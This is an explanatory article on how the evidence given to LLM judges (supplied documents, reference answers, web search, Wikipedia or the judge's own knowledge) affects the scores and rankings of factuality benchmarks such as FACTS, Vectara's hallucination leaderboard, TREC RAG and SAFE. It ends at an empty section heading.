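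Such a comparison may not reveal whether automatic lists are missing facts. A model may leave out facts it hasn't learned, and people who review its list may approve it without noticing. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends having people write the first entries and AI then extend them. Nugget lists also measure only which of their facts an answer includes, so the metric needs another source to check any additional claims.

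### The cost of good references

Each finance question in Krumdick and colleagues' study took about an hour to create. At that rate, writing enough questions to make a gap between scores of 50 and 45 percent statistically significant would take about 760 hours of expert work, even with perfect grading. Having people check model-written answers should take less time.

A reference can be reused for every new model, whereas human graders have to start over each time. But public references can end up in training data, and a model that has memorised them will score well without being more accurate in general. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. Keeping some questions private, as Artificial Analysis does, makes this less likely, though outsiders then can't check those references for errors.

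## When do supplied documents help to tell models apart?

Many tasks come with evidence, such as an article to summarise or a contract to answer questions about, so nobody has to write a reference answer. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, such documents helped tell models apart on MS MARCO but made it harder on HotpotQA and the two news datasets, where the models had to write without seeing the documents. Faithfulness tests give the model and the judge the same text. They can separate models well if the documents are hard enough to cause mistakes and the judge detects those mistakes.

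### Checking an answer against its document

Suppose a model has to summarise an article about the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The article misprints the opening year as 1923 instead of 1932 and doesn't name the builder. The judge checks each claim in the summary against the article and accepts those that the article states or implies.

| Claim in the summary | True? | In the article? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
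| The bridge opened in 1923 | No | Yes | Accepted |
| The bridge opened in 1932 | Yes | No, the article contradicts it | Rejected |
| Dorman Long built the bridge | Yes | No | Rejected |

A model that copies the misprint therefore scores higher than one that corrects it. This is reasonable if the instructions forbid outside knowledge, as they usually do in these tests. The judge also has all the evidence it needs, so no faithful claim can fail because a search missed the right page.

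### The four parts of FACTS

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, which Google launched with the data-science site Kaggle in December 2025, averages a model's scores on four tests. Kaggle runs the models and keeps some of the questions private. Only one test, Grounding, gives the judge a supplied document as evidence.

For Grounding, people wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each assess a whole response and accept it only if the document supports every claim that needs support. They also reject responses that don't properly address the request. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, the answer "the company faced challenges" scores zero, even though it may be faithful to the annual report.

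Parametric has 2,104 short questions that models must answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Three people checked each reference answer and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the model's answer with the reference three times, and the score is the average of the three grades.

The Search test has 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps to answer, and every model uses the same search engine. Gemini 2.0 Flash judges the answers without searching, by comparing each one with a reference that three people have checked.

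Multimodal has 1,522 questions about images. For each question, people listed the essential facts and some optional ones. A response must cover most of the essential facts without contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge, so the judge relies partly on what it learned in training. One response covered all the essential facts about a mural but failed because it said the artist's name was in white text on the mural, when it is in black text below it.

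### How good are the judges?

To choose judges for Grounding, the researchers compared several models' verdicts with human verdicts on 320 responses. They scored the models by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on grounded responses (those the document fully supports) and ungrounded ones. The published precision and recall figures imply that 252 responses were grounded and 68 were not. From these counts we can calculate a, the share of grounded responses that a judge accepted, and b, the share of ungrounded responses that it accepted.

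| Judge | Used in | Agreement with people | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First version | 81% | 99% | 85% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | First version | 76% | 88% | 71% | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First version | 68% | 79% | 72% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Current version | 76% | 83% | 51% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | Current version | 72% | 73% | 32% | 0.40 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts matched human verdicts most often, but mainly because it accepted almost every response. A judge that accepted every response would have matched them 79 percent of the time. On average, the current judges preserve about 36 percent of the true gap between two models, nearly three times as much as the three earlier judges. These estimates are rough because only 68 responses were ungrounded.

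The new judges also lowered the scores. The best model scored 83.6 percent when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version, and LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a self-reported 87.8 percent for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2 percent with the same prompts and the new judges.

That may be close to the maximum. If the error rates in the table apply to every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78, and one with no grounded responses would score about 42. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored even lower, at 36.2 and 29.3, so either the judges are stricter with some models than with others, or many of these two models' responses failed the check for addressing the request.

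Both judges were also among the models tested, and they came second and third. The researchers used judges from two companies to limit self-preference, but this doesn't help models from other companies. Still, sharing a developer with a judge doesn't guarantee a high score, since GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0.

For Multimodal, a − b is 0.47 for covering the essential facts and 0.61 for avoiding contradictions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives no figures for agreement with human graders on Parametric or Search, but it does report that a panel of three judges from different companies ranked the models on Parametric in the same order as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

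### Spread and order across the four parts

The launch results cover 15 models, all of which now have successors. The last column below shows an estimate of how many of the 105 pairs differ significantly, based on the published confidence intervals and without correcting for multiple tests.

| Part | Judge's evidence | Lowest and highest score | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Supplied document | 29.3 to 74.2 | 95 |
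| Parametric | Reference answer | 15.8 to 76.4 | 95 |
| Search | Reference answer | 60.0 to 83.8 | 77 |
| Multimodal | List of facts, image, common knowledge | 17.7 to 46.9 | 72 |

Grounding separates as many pairs of models as Parametric, even though its scores cover a narrower range and its judges make many mistakes. A test based on supplied documents can therefore tell models apart well. But the parts also differ in task and number of questions, so the table can't show whether documents work better or worse than reference answers.

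The order of the models changes greatly between parts. Kendall's tau is 0.18 between Grounding and Parametric and 0.09 between Grounding and Search. The model o3 ranks fourth on Parametric and fourteenth on Grounding. Differences in evidence can't be the main reason, because tau is only 0.14 between Parametric and Search even though both use reference answers. Remembering facts, searching for them and staying faithful to a document seem to be largely separate abilities.

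How much a newer model improves on an older one also depends on the part of the benchmark. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35 percent fewer on Parametric, but it scored five points lower on Grounding.

How the researchers chose questions may also have affected the ranking. They removed every Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and that model came last on Search. For Parametric, they removed questions that any of five open-weight models answered correctly. None of those five is among the 15 models on the leaderboard, which makes the selection fairer.

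### When nearly every summary is faithful

A test becomes less able to tell models apart when most of them score close to the maximum, which is known as a ceiling effect. This happened to the hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. Each model summarises a set of articles, using only the information in them. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5.

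The original test had 1,000 articles. As models improved, their scores clustered at the top, and in late 2025 the company replaced the articles with 7,731 new ones. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, and about half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device.

Both changes should help, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose that on easy articles one model hallucinates in 2 percent of summaries and another in 1 percent, and that on hard articles the rates are 10 percent and 5 percent. Suppose also that a judge catches 80 percent of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 5 percent of faithful ones. The table shows how many articles it takes for the gap between the two models to reach 1.96 standard errors.

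| | Easy articles (1% and 2%) | Hard articles (5% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | about 1,130 | about 210 |
| Imperfect judge | about 7,900 | about 520 |

With a perfect judge and low hallucination rates, the gap between a model with rate h and one with rate 2h on n articles is about √(nh/3) standard errors. Using articles that cause hallucinations five times as often therefore helps tell the models apart about as much as using five times as many articles. With the imperfect judge, harder articles help even more. On the easy set, 86 percent of the summaries it flags for the better model are false alarms, so the ranking depends heavily on what triggers false alarms, which could be something irrelevant, such as writing style.

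On the new articles, rates rose and differed more between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at 3.3 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6 percent and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10 percent. With more than 7,000 articles, a gap of ten points can't be due to chance. Rates were also higher for complex articles than simple ones and generally rose with article length.

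Part of this increase may come from HHEM making more mistakes on long technical documents, and Vectara reports no human check of HHEM's verdicts on the new articles. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) uses a different judge, whose prompt includes human-annotated examples, and reports rates from 6.3 to 20.7 percent for 12 selected models. Large differences between models therefore also appear with a judge other than HHEM.

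Refusals could also affect the ranking, because they don't count towards a model's hallucination rate. A model is eligible for the published list of the 25 best if it summarised at least 95 percent of the articles. In an extreme case, a model that would hallucinate on 8 percent of articles could refuse to summarise most of those, equal to 5 percent of the total, and its rate would fall to 3.2 percent, just ahead of the leader. The leaderboard publishes the share of articles each model summarised, but it has no equivalent of the FACTS check for evasive answers.

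### One verdict for the whole response

Grounding and Vectara's test both fail a response for a single unsupported claim, which widens the gaps between models' scores. Suppose two models write 20 independent claims per response, and the document supports 99 percent of one model's claims and 98 percent of the other's. Their factual precision differs by one point, but 82 percent of the first model's responses contain no unsupported claims, compared with 67 percent of the second's, a gap of 15 points.

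The noise grows too, so with perfect judging either method needs about 60 responses per model to make the difference significant.

All-or-nothing verdicts also penalise longer responses. If the first model wrote 40 claims per response instead of 20, only 67 percent of its responses would be free of errors. It would then tie with a model that writes 20 claims per response and gets them wrong twice as often.

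### Do the cited passages support the answer?

Some systems choose their own documents. In TREC's retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track, each system draws on a collection of web passages and cites passages to support each sentence of its answer. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on these citations with those of human assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC. The comparison covered 45 submissions on 36 topics.

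The judge reads one sentence and the first passage that sentence cites, then chooses full support (1 point), partial support (0.5) or no support (0). In an example of partial support from *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the sentence says that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates and that inequality remains a concern. The passage mentions Robinson's entry into baseball but doesn't support the whole sentence.

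Weighted precision averages the points over the sentences with citations, and weighted recall averages them over all sentences. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one sentence without a citation scores 0.75 for precision and 0.5 for recall. The two measures can rank submissions differently. One submission scored 0.70 for precision and 0.45 for recall, while another scored 0.65 for both.

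On 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, and they agreed with it on 56 percent of 6,742 sentences. Chance agreement would be about 34 percent, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.33. GPT-4o was also more lenient, averaging 0.64 points per sentence against the assessors' 0.53.

Even so, they ranked the 45 submissions similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79, which means they ordered at most about 100 of the 990 pairs differently. Averaging about 150 verdicts per submission removes much of the disagreement over individual sentences, and leniency does not affect the order if it is the same for every submission. The pairs they ordered differently may still include many of the closest competitors.

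On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Seeing the verdict probably caused some of this increase, so the 56 percent figure is better evidence of how well GPT-4o can replace a person.

The assessors were sometimes wrong when they disagreed with GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed sentences. This person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had accepted sentences that the passage didn't support, possibly because they relied on what they already knew.

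GPT-4o made different mistakes. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, or labelled a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme. A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the assessors. But both models labelled about half of the disputed sentences as partial support, so they may share a bias.

Upadhyay and colleagues kept the procedure for the 2025 track, with GPT-OSS 120B as the automatic judge. The procedure still checks only the first passage cited for each sentence, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two passages can lose points. Submissions that use their own search also supply their own evidence, as Bing Chat did in Huang and colleagues' second experiment.

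## What changes when claims are checked against web search or Wikipedia?

In the most direct comparison so far, published in October 2026, Amatya and colleagues used the same judge to score the same claims against web search and against Wikipedia. Switching from web search to Wikipedia cut one model's factual precision from 0.351 to 0.140, and two models that had ranked below it now ranked above it.

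### The same biographies, checked twice

The comparison covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and five versions of it trained to be more factual. FLAME and FactAlign learn from examples of better and worse answers. KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for writing better answers. Each model wrote biographies of the same 489 people.

Amatya and colleagues extracted the claims with VeriScore and checked them against web search results. They then checked the same claims against a 2023 copy of the subject's Wikipedia article. A keyword search picked 25-word passages from the article, and the judge read those instead of web snippets.

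| Model | Claims per biography | Precision, web | Precision, web, relevant claims only | Precision, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.140 |
| FLAME | 23.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | Above base |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.344 | 0.284 | Not above base |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281* | 0.237* | Below base* |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | Above base* |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.372* | Highest |

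An asterisk marks a difference from the base model that the researchers describe as significant after correcting for multiple tests.

FAITH ranks first in every column, but its precision means little because its average biography is three words long and contains less than one claim. Among the other four versions, only KnowRL differs significantly from the base model with plain web search, and it is worse. With Wikipedia, two versions differ significantly from the base model: KnowRL is still worse, and FactGRPO is better.

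One additional significant result is only weak evidence that checking claims against Wikipedia separates models more reliably. The study compared each version only with the base model, so it did not test ten of the 15 pairs.

Web search and Wikipedia led to different verdicts on 27 percent of the base model's claims. An average biography had about seven claims supported only by the web and about 0.5 supported only by the Wikipedia article. Across the models, Wikipedia supported about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Much of this gap may come from checking claims against short pieces of a single article.

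A second test in the same study used far more of Wikipedia, and the choice of source made little difference. Amatya and colleagues compared the developers' released version of FactAlign with its base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 190 questions about varied topics. FactAlign's lead in F1@100 was 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 points with an index of 33 million Wikipedia passages. The confidence interval for the web lead was 1.3 to 4.2 points, which includes the Wikipedia lead.

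### True claims about the wrong subject

The ranking of the biographies may have changed partly because checking irrelevant claims against the two sources gives different results. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model said it had no information about him and described garden designers in general. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China. VeriScore extracted claims from the Suarez response, such as "Garden designers consider the climate when designing gardens", and found support for them on the web.

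Such claims are true, so a web search can confirm them, but an article about Suarez is unlikely to mention them. Checking against the subject's article therefore also tests whether a claim is relevant, although nobody designed it to.

Every model that wrote full biographies made some irrelevant claims, which appeared in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, depending on the model. When Amatya and colleagues used another language model to remove credit for these claims, the base model lost 6.8 points of precision and FactGRPO lost 4.1. FactGRPO and FLAME then moved above the base model, as they did when claims were checked against Wikipedia, even though the evidence still came from the web.

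This does not prove that relevance caused the whole change, and the filter makes mistakes. In a human check, it was right about 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed. Still, the matching result suggests that a metric should test relevance separately. Otherwise, changing the source also changes how much irrelevant material counts.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, left SAFE's relevance filter out of their metric because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the responses. Their main experiments used GPT-4o, a much stronger model than those in the biography comparison. A filter may matter most for weaker models, which more often lack information about the person in the question.

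### Which ranking deserves more trust?

Two members of Amatya's team checked 300 claims by hand, 50 from each model. They saw up to ten web results for each claim and, for biographies, up to ten passages from the Wikipedia article, but not the automatic verdicts. They could mark a claim as supported, not supported or undecidable from the evidence. The analysis treats the last two labels as one, as the judge does.

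On claims where both people gave the same label, they confirmed 97 percent of the judge's "supported" verdicts with web search and 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones. With Wikipedia, the figures were 76 and 78 percent. The judge's "supported" verdicts with web search therefore almost always match the evidence, but its "unsupported" verdicts often miss support that the evidence contains.

These percentages are not the judge's error rates. The researchers chose equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected, whereas a real set of biographies contains more rejected ones. The rates a and b depend on that mix. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of all claims, people confirm a share c of the accepted claims, and they confirm a share r of the rejected ones. Then

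a = q·c / [q·c + (1 − q)(1 − r)]

b = q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)·r]

Here a is the share of claims the judge accepts when the retrieved evidence supports them, and b is the share it accepts when the evidence does not. For the base model, q was about 0.43 with web search and 0.20 with Wikipedia, pooling all its claims.

| | Web search | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| a, if the judge accepted half of all claims | 0.73 | 0.78 |
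| b, if the judge accepted half of all claims | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| a, at the base model's acceptance rate | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| b, at the base model's acceptance rate | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| a − b, at the base model's acceptance rate | 0.65 | 0.39 |

On a balanced mix of claims, the judge seems to find support in Wikipedia slightly more often than on the web. On the real mix, it misses more than half of the claims that the Wikipedia passages support, because most claims fail the Wikipedia check and even a modest error rate among those failures produces many missed claims.

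The estimates are rough. They leave out claims on which the two people disagreed, which are probably the hardest, and they don't adjust for the sample having been balanced for relevance. The 65 percent figure is based on about 80 rejected claims, so its margin of error is about ten points either way.

On this evidence, web verdicts are the better starting point. The judge is more accurate with web evidence, and the web also covers more true claims, though this audit does not measure coverage. But the unfiltered web ranking rewards irrelevant facts. The firmest conclusion is that KnowRL is less precise than the base model, which holds in every check.

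FactGRPO's advantage is less certain. When only relevant claims are counted, its F1@K under web search is 0.017 higher than the base model's, and the gain is significant when K is 20 but not when K is 23. It also writes fewer supported claims per biography, 10.1 compared with 12.0.

The audit cannot show whether the judge is equally accurate on all six models, because 50 claims per model are too few to estimate separate error rates. The two people also did not look for evidence that the search had missed, so a true claim could still count as unsupported.

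Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing whether claims were true by having three students with full internet access check 786 claims from 18 biographies written by three models. FActScore, which uses one Wikipedia page, agreed with the students' majority verdict on 70 percent of the claims, and SAFE, which uses Google, agreed on 84 percent. The difference in sources is probably the main reason for this gap, although SAFE's rewriting of vague claims may also have helped. With only 18 biographies, a few unusual subjects could also have affected the result.

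### SAFE against human annotators in 2024

SAFE was the first of these metrics whose developers presented web search as better than human checking. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reported that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the annotators. Its developers described such systems as capable of "superhuman" performance.

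Gary Marcus, a researcher who often criticises claims about AI, objected that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". A test against expert fact-checkers would have been more convincing.

SAFE and the human annotators also used different evidence. The annotators, who labelled the claims for Min and colleagues, had to reject any claim they couldn't find in Wikipedia, while SAFE could accept it if another website supported it. Some of SAFE's wins may therefore come from the web's wider coverage rather than better judgement.

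If SAFE had been right every time it agreed with the annotators, its overall accuracy would have been about 93 percent. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 84 percent, though from different biographies, suggests that SAFE and the annotators sometimes made the same mistake.

SAFE's developers also used it to rank 13 models, all now obsolete, from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and PaLM 2 families, and found that larger models generally made fewer errors. The test against annotators compared verdicts on single claims, so it doesn't show whether SAFE put the 13 models in the right order.

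### Why the same search can give different evidence

Search engine results can vary with time, location, usage limits and software versions, according to Fang and Mackenzie (2026) in *FactSearch*. They also point out that companies don't disclose how they rank pages. If researchers score one model in March and another in September, part of the gap in their scores may come from changes in the search engine.

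Scoring one model twice on 64 questions produced a difference of 1.5 points, more than half of FactAlign's measured lead. Amatya and colleagues therefore scored all the models together for the FactAlign comparison, which reduces the effect of this variation. The variation may come from several parts of the metric. For example, two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the responses.

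Snippets cause a different kind of error when they leave out relevant evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe SAFE checking whether the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. SAFE marked the claim as unsupported, although his Wikipedia article discusses his stage career over several paragraphs. The snippets gave mainly his birth date and his film and television work. Some also carried Google's note "Missing: career plays", which means only that a page lacks those search words.

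More searches don't always help. For the claim that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations, SAFE's searches repeatedly returned a snippet that began "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA." These totals cover awards of every kind, but SAFE counted the 50 as Academy Award nominations and rejected a true claim. Each extra search that returned the snippet made the misleading number more prominent.

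Full pages would prevent errors like these, but the pages themselves may be unreliable. They may contain text written by the model under evaluation or a related model. The public site of *LLMpedia* holds about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that three families of models wrote from memory, each with a permanent address and a warning that it may be wrong. If a metric's search returned one of these articles, a mistake GPT-5-mini made there could count as support when the model repeats it in a new answer. That would raise b for one model and not for its competitors, which could reverse a ranking.

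Nobody appears to have measured how often such pages lead factuality metrics to accept claims. The risk should grow as models write more of the web. A copy of Wikipedia from before language models became widespread largely avoids this risk, but it doesn't cover anything that has happened since.

### A search engine under the researcher's control

To address unstable results, Fang and Mackenzie run the search software themselves. Their system, FactSearch, generates two queries for each claim and sends them to SearXNG, an open-source program that collects results from several search engines. The judge then uses the returned snippets to label the claim factual or not factual.

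SearXNG lets researchers choose the search engines and the number of results, and it removes the fee for each search. It does not give them a stable index, because by default it sends queries to Brave, Qwant, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Startpage, which can change at any time. Fang and Mackenzie acknowledge that results will vary over time even if the rest of the system stays the same.

Fang and Mackenzie tested FactSearch on 50 questions and answers from the FacTool study. With GPT-4 as the judge, FactSearch labelled 91 percent of claims correctly, compared with 84 percent for FacTool. For whole answers, the figures were 80 and 78 percent, a difference of one answer. They copied FacTool's results from the 2023 paper, so the two systems searched the web about three years apart. They report no repeated runs, which would have directly tested whether FactSearch gives more stable results.

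Using several engines also increased the number of conflicts between sources. FactSearch usually rejects a claim when its sources disagree, which lowers b but also a. Fang and Mackenzie consider this the safer mistake for fact-checking, but when ranking models, it could penalise models that write about disputed subjects.

### Searching only selected sites

*LLMpedia* tries to improve the evidence by choosing which websites count. It gives 133 domains quality scores of up to 100, with *Britannica* at the top and the health site WebMD lowest at 72. Only pages from sites that score at least 60 are eligible for full reading. The system blocks Wikipedia to keep it separate from the web evidence, and also blocks social media, online shops and Perplexity, an AI answer engine.

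Sites that aren't on the list also pass if their address ends in .edu, .gov or .org, because they get a score of 70. Anyone can register a .org address. The system also finds its pages through an outside search service and uses snippets when it can't open a page. The selection therefore removes many poor sources but doesn't make the results stable.

The system also searches only for the subject's name, not for the claim, because searching for a false claim could favour pages that repeat it. This lowers coverage, since three general pages about a person may not mention a minor detail that a specific query would have found.

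The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, labels each claim as supported, refuted, or, if the evidence doesn't settle it, insufficient. These labels can depend heavily on the source of the evidence. For one article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six unsettled. The selected websites supported five of those six.

On better-known subjects, the pattern reversed. For 1,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia topics, the researchers compared LLMpedia's articles, which GPT-5-mini had written from memory, with those in xAI's Grokipedia.

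| Verdict | LLMpedia, Wikipedia evidence | Grokipedia, Wikipedia evidence | LLMpedia, web evidence | Grokipedia, web evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 86.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Insufficient | 13.3% | 19.1% | 23.0% | 24.9% |

Wikipedia supported more claims here than the web did, the opposite of what Amatya and colleagues found. These topics have long, well-maintained Wikipedia articles, and the judge received the whole article instead of 25-word passages. The web evidence was at most three pages, found without searching for the claim. How a metric searches and how much of each page the judge reads can therefore determine which source has better coverage, so "web" and "Wikipedia" are too broad to describe the evidence.

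The published standard deviations allow a rough test of the gaps if the articles are treated as separate samples. LLMpedia's lead in supported claims is about five standard errors when claims are checked against Wikipedia but only about two when they are checked against the web, which is just enough for statistical significance. The gap in refuted claims is 1.0 point, or between four and five standard errors, with either source.

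Refuted claims may therefore give a steadier comparison when coverage is uneven, since missing evidence can't refute anything. The evidence for this comes from only two encyclopedias. Grokipedia's articles are more than three times as long as the other's, so the ten claims taken from each may have come from more obscure details.

The refuted label is also the judge's least reliable. A human annotator confirmed 27 of 33 refuted verdicts based on Wikipedia and 7 of 10 based on the web. As in Amatya and colleagues' audit, these samples contained equal numbers of each verdict, so they don't give error rates for real articles. Only about 1 percent of claims are refuted, so if the judge wrongly refutes even a small share of claims, those errors could make up much of the refuted total.

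The way a metric counts unsettled claims can change the gap between models more than the choice of source does. On subjects that three models had all written about, Wikipedia supported 88.6 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims and 79.1 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's, a gap of 9.5 points. Leaving out the claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle, which are marked "insufficient", raises the scores to 98.5 and 95.2 percent and reduces the gap to 3.3 points. GPT-5-mini scores higher either way, but the larger gap depends on counting unsettled claims the same as false ones.

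## Can the judge model's own knowledge replace external evidence?

A judge that relies only on what it learned in training needs no search engine, documents or reference answers. Strong models can now check many well-known facts this way. The method is risky for ranking models, though, because a judge may share more of one model's mistakes than another's. External evidence reduces that risk only if the judge uses it, and several experiments have found that some judges often ignore it.

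### The case for skipping the search

Searching for evidence takes time, depends on good queries and can return misleading text. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) argues that judge models already hold much of the knowledge they need. In the paper's timing test, a small judge took about 0.95 seconds per claim with five Google snippets and 0.25 seconds without them.

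Three small open models judged claims from nine collections. The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the percentage chance that a judge rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The judges averaged 77.5 with search and 72.0 without it.

Search helped one of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, on only two of the nine collections. Its score rose from 62.9 to 74.4 on the real-world claims in AVeriTeC, and from 51.9 to 73.3 on X-Fact, which covers 25 languages. On the other seven, search made no difference or lowered the score by up to 2.8 points. The X-Fact gain is uncertain because the published scores with search match those for another collection on both of the study's measures, which may be a copying error.

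Larger judges have more knowledge of their own. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 without search, higher than the small judges did with search. The study didn't test GPT-4.1 with search, so it doesn't show how much external evidence would have helped it.

Some facts are missing from the judge's training, which limits how well its own knowledge can replace external evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the example of a drug dosage that has to match current prescribing information. A judge without that information has to rely on what seems likely, so it may accept a plausible but wrong dosage or reject a correct, updated one.

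### FActScore with and without passages

In 2023, Min and colleagues had two judge models score biographies written by three models, all now obsolete, and compared the results with human scores. One of the three biography writers, PerplexityAI, searched the web before answering. The table shows each estimated score, with its error in brackets.

| Judge | Evidence | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Right order? |
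|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Wikipedia | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Inst-LLaMA | None | 49.6 (+7.1) | 50.5 (−7.8) | 36.8 (−34.7) | No |
| Inst-LLaMA | Passages | 56.6 (+14.1) | 75.4 (+17.1) | 71.6 (+0.1) | No |
| Inst-LLaMA | Passages and word-probability test | 41.1 (−1.4) | 58.7 (+0.4) | 61.6 (−9.9) | Yes |
| ChatGPT | None | 82.1 (+39.6) | 90.1 (+31.7) | 74.8 (+3.3) | No |
| ChatGPT | Passages | 47.6 (+5.1) | 65.1 (+6.8) | 72.3 (+0.8) | Yes |
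| ChatGPT | Passages and word-probability test | 37.3 (−5.2) | 53.6 (−4.7) | 62.8 (−8.7) | Yes |

Without passages, both judges ranked the most accurate model last. A judge that is better than chance can't rank a more accurate model below a less accurate one if its error rates are the same for every model, so these judges' error rates must have differed between models.

ChatGPT accepted an especially large share of the unsupported claims in its own biographies. To give these biographies a score of 90.1, it must have accepted at least about 76 percent of those claims, even if it also accepted every supported one. The same calculation gives a minimum of 69 percent for InstructGPT, which has the same developer, but only 12 percent for PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI often copied details from web pages, and a judge relying on its own knowledge probably didn't recognise many of them.

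Min and colleagues concluded that retrieval consistently helps. But for the weaker judge, Inst-LLaMA, adding passages alone roughly doubled the error on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and the judge still ranked the models in the wrong order.

### Reading and remembering are different skills

*Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison on single claims about subjects in Wikipedia. The judge models received either ten retrieved passages or none.

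| Claims | ChatGPT, no evidence | ChatGPT, passages | FLAN-T5, no evidence | FLAN-T5, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 82.0% | 92.8% | 74.4% | 93.8% |
| BoolQ-FV | 73.1% | 87.3% | 56.0% | 85.5% |
| FM2 | 66.7% | 79.1% | 59.5% | 82.0% |

On BoolQ-FV, labeling every claim true would be correct 70.6 percent of the time, so ChatGPT's own knowledge added very little. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 produced the least factual text in the study. As a judge, it did worse than ChatGPT without passages but about as well with them, so a judge model doesn't need to have the facts stored if the passages supply them.

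Bad evidence was worse than no evidence. Ten random Wikipedia passages lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on FEVER from 82.0 to 61.5 percent. One false sentence that pointed to the wrong verdict lowered accuracy to 24.0 percent for ChatGPT and 9.4 percent for FLAN-T5. ChatGPT followed the false sentence less often, probably because it relied more on its own knowledge. That reliance lowers accuracy when the evidence is right and the model's knowledge is wrong.

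### Have stronger judges closed the gap?

Models have narrowed the gap between their own knowledge and external evidence for familiar facts, but DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that political claims remain difficult. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, they tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro F1, which gives each rating equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

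Relying on memory, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, and models trained to reason before answering gained an average of 0.06. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Two Gemini models did worse with search and rarely cited any page.

These gains overstate the value of evidence, because the search often found PolitiFact's own verdict. GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article for 46 percent of claims. In another condition, the best model reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact articles, but each summary stated the verdict. The low scores from memory also overstate the weakness of the models' own knowledge, because choosing among six ratings is harder than deciding whether a simple claim is true.

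In the solar-cell study, a much newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, graded answers about as well from memory as with retrieved material, and far better when given the correct answer. On a specialised subject, a strong judge's memory can therefore be as useful as poor evidence. No study seems to have tested a current judge on ordinary long answers, with and without search, and also checked the ranking of models.

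### Judges that overrule the reference

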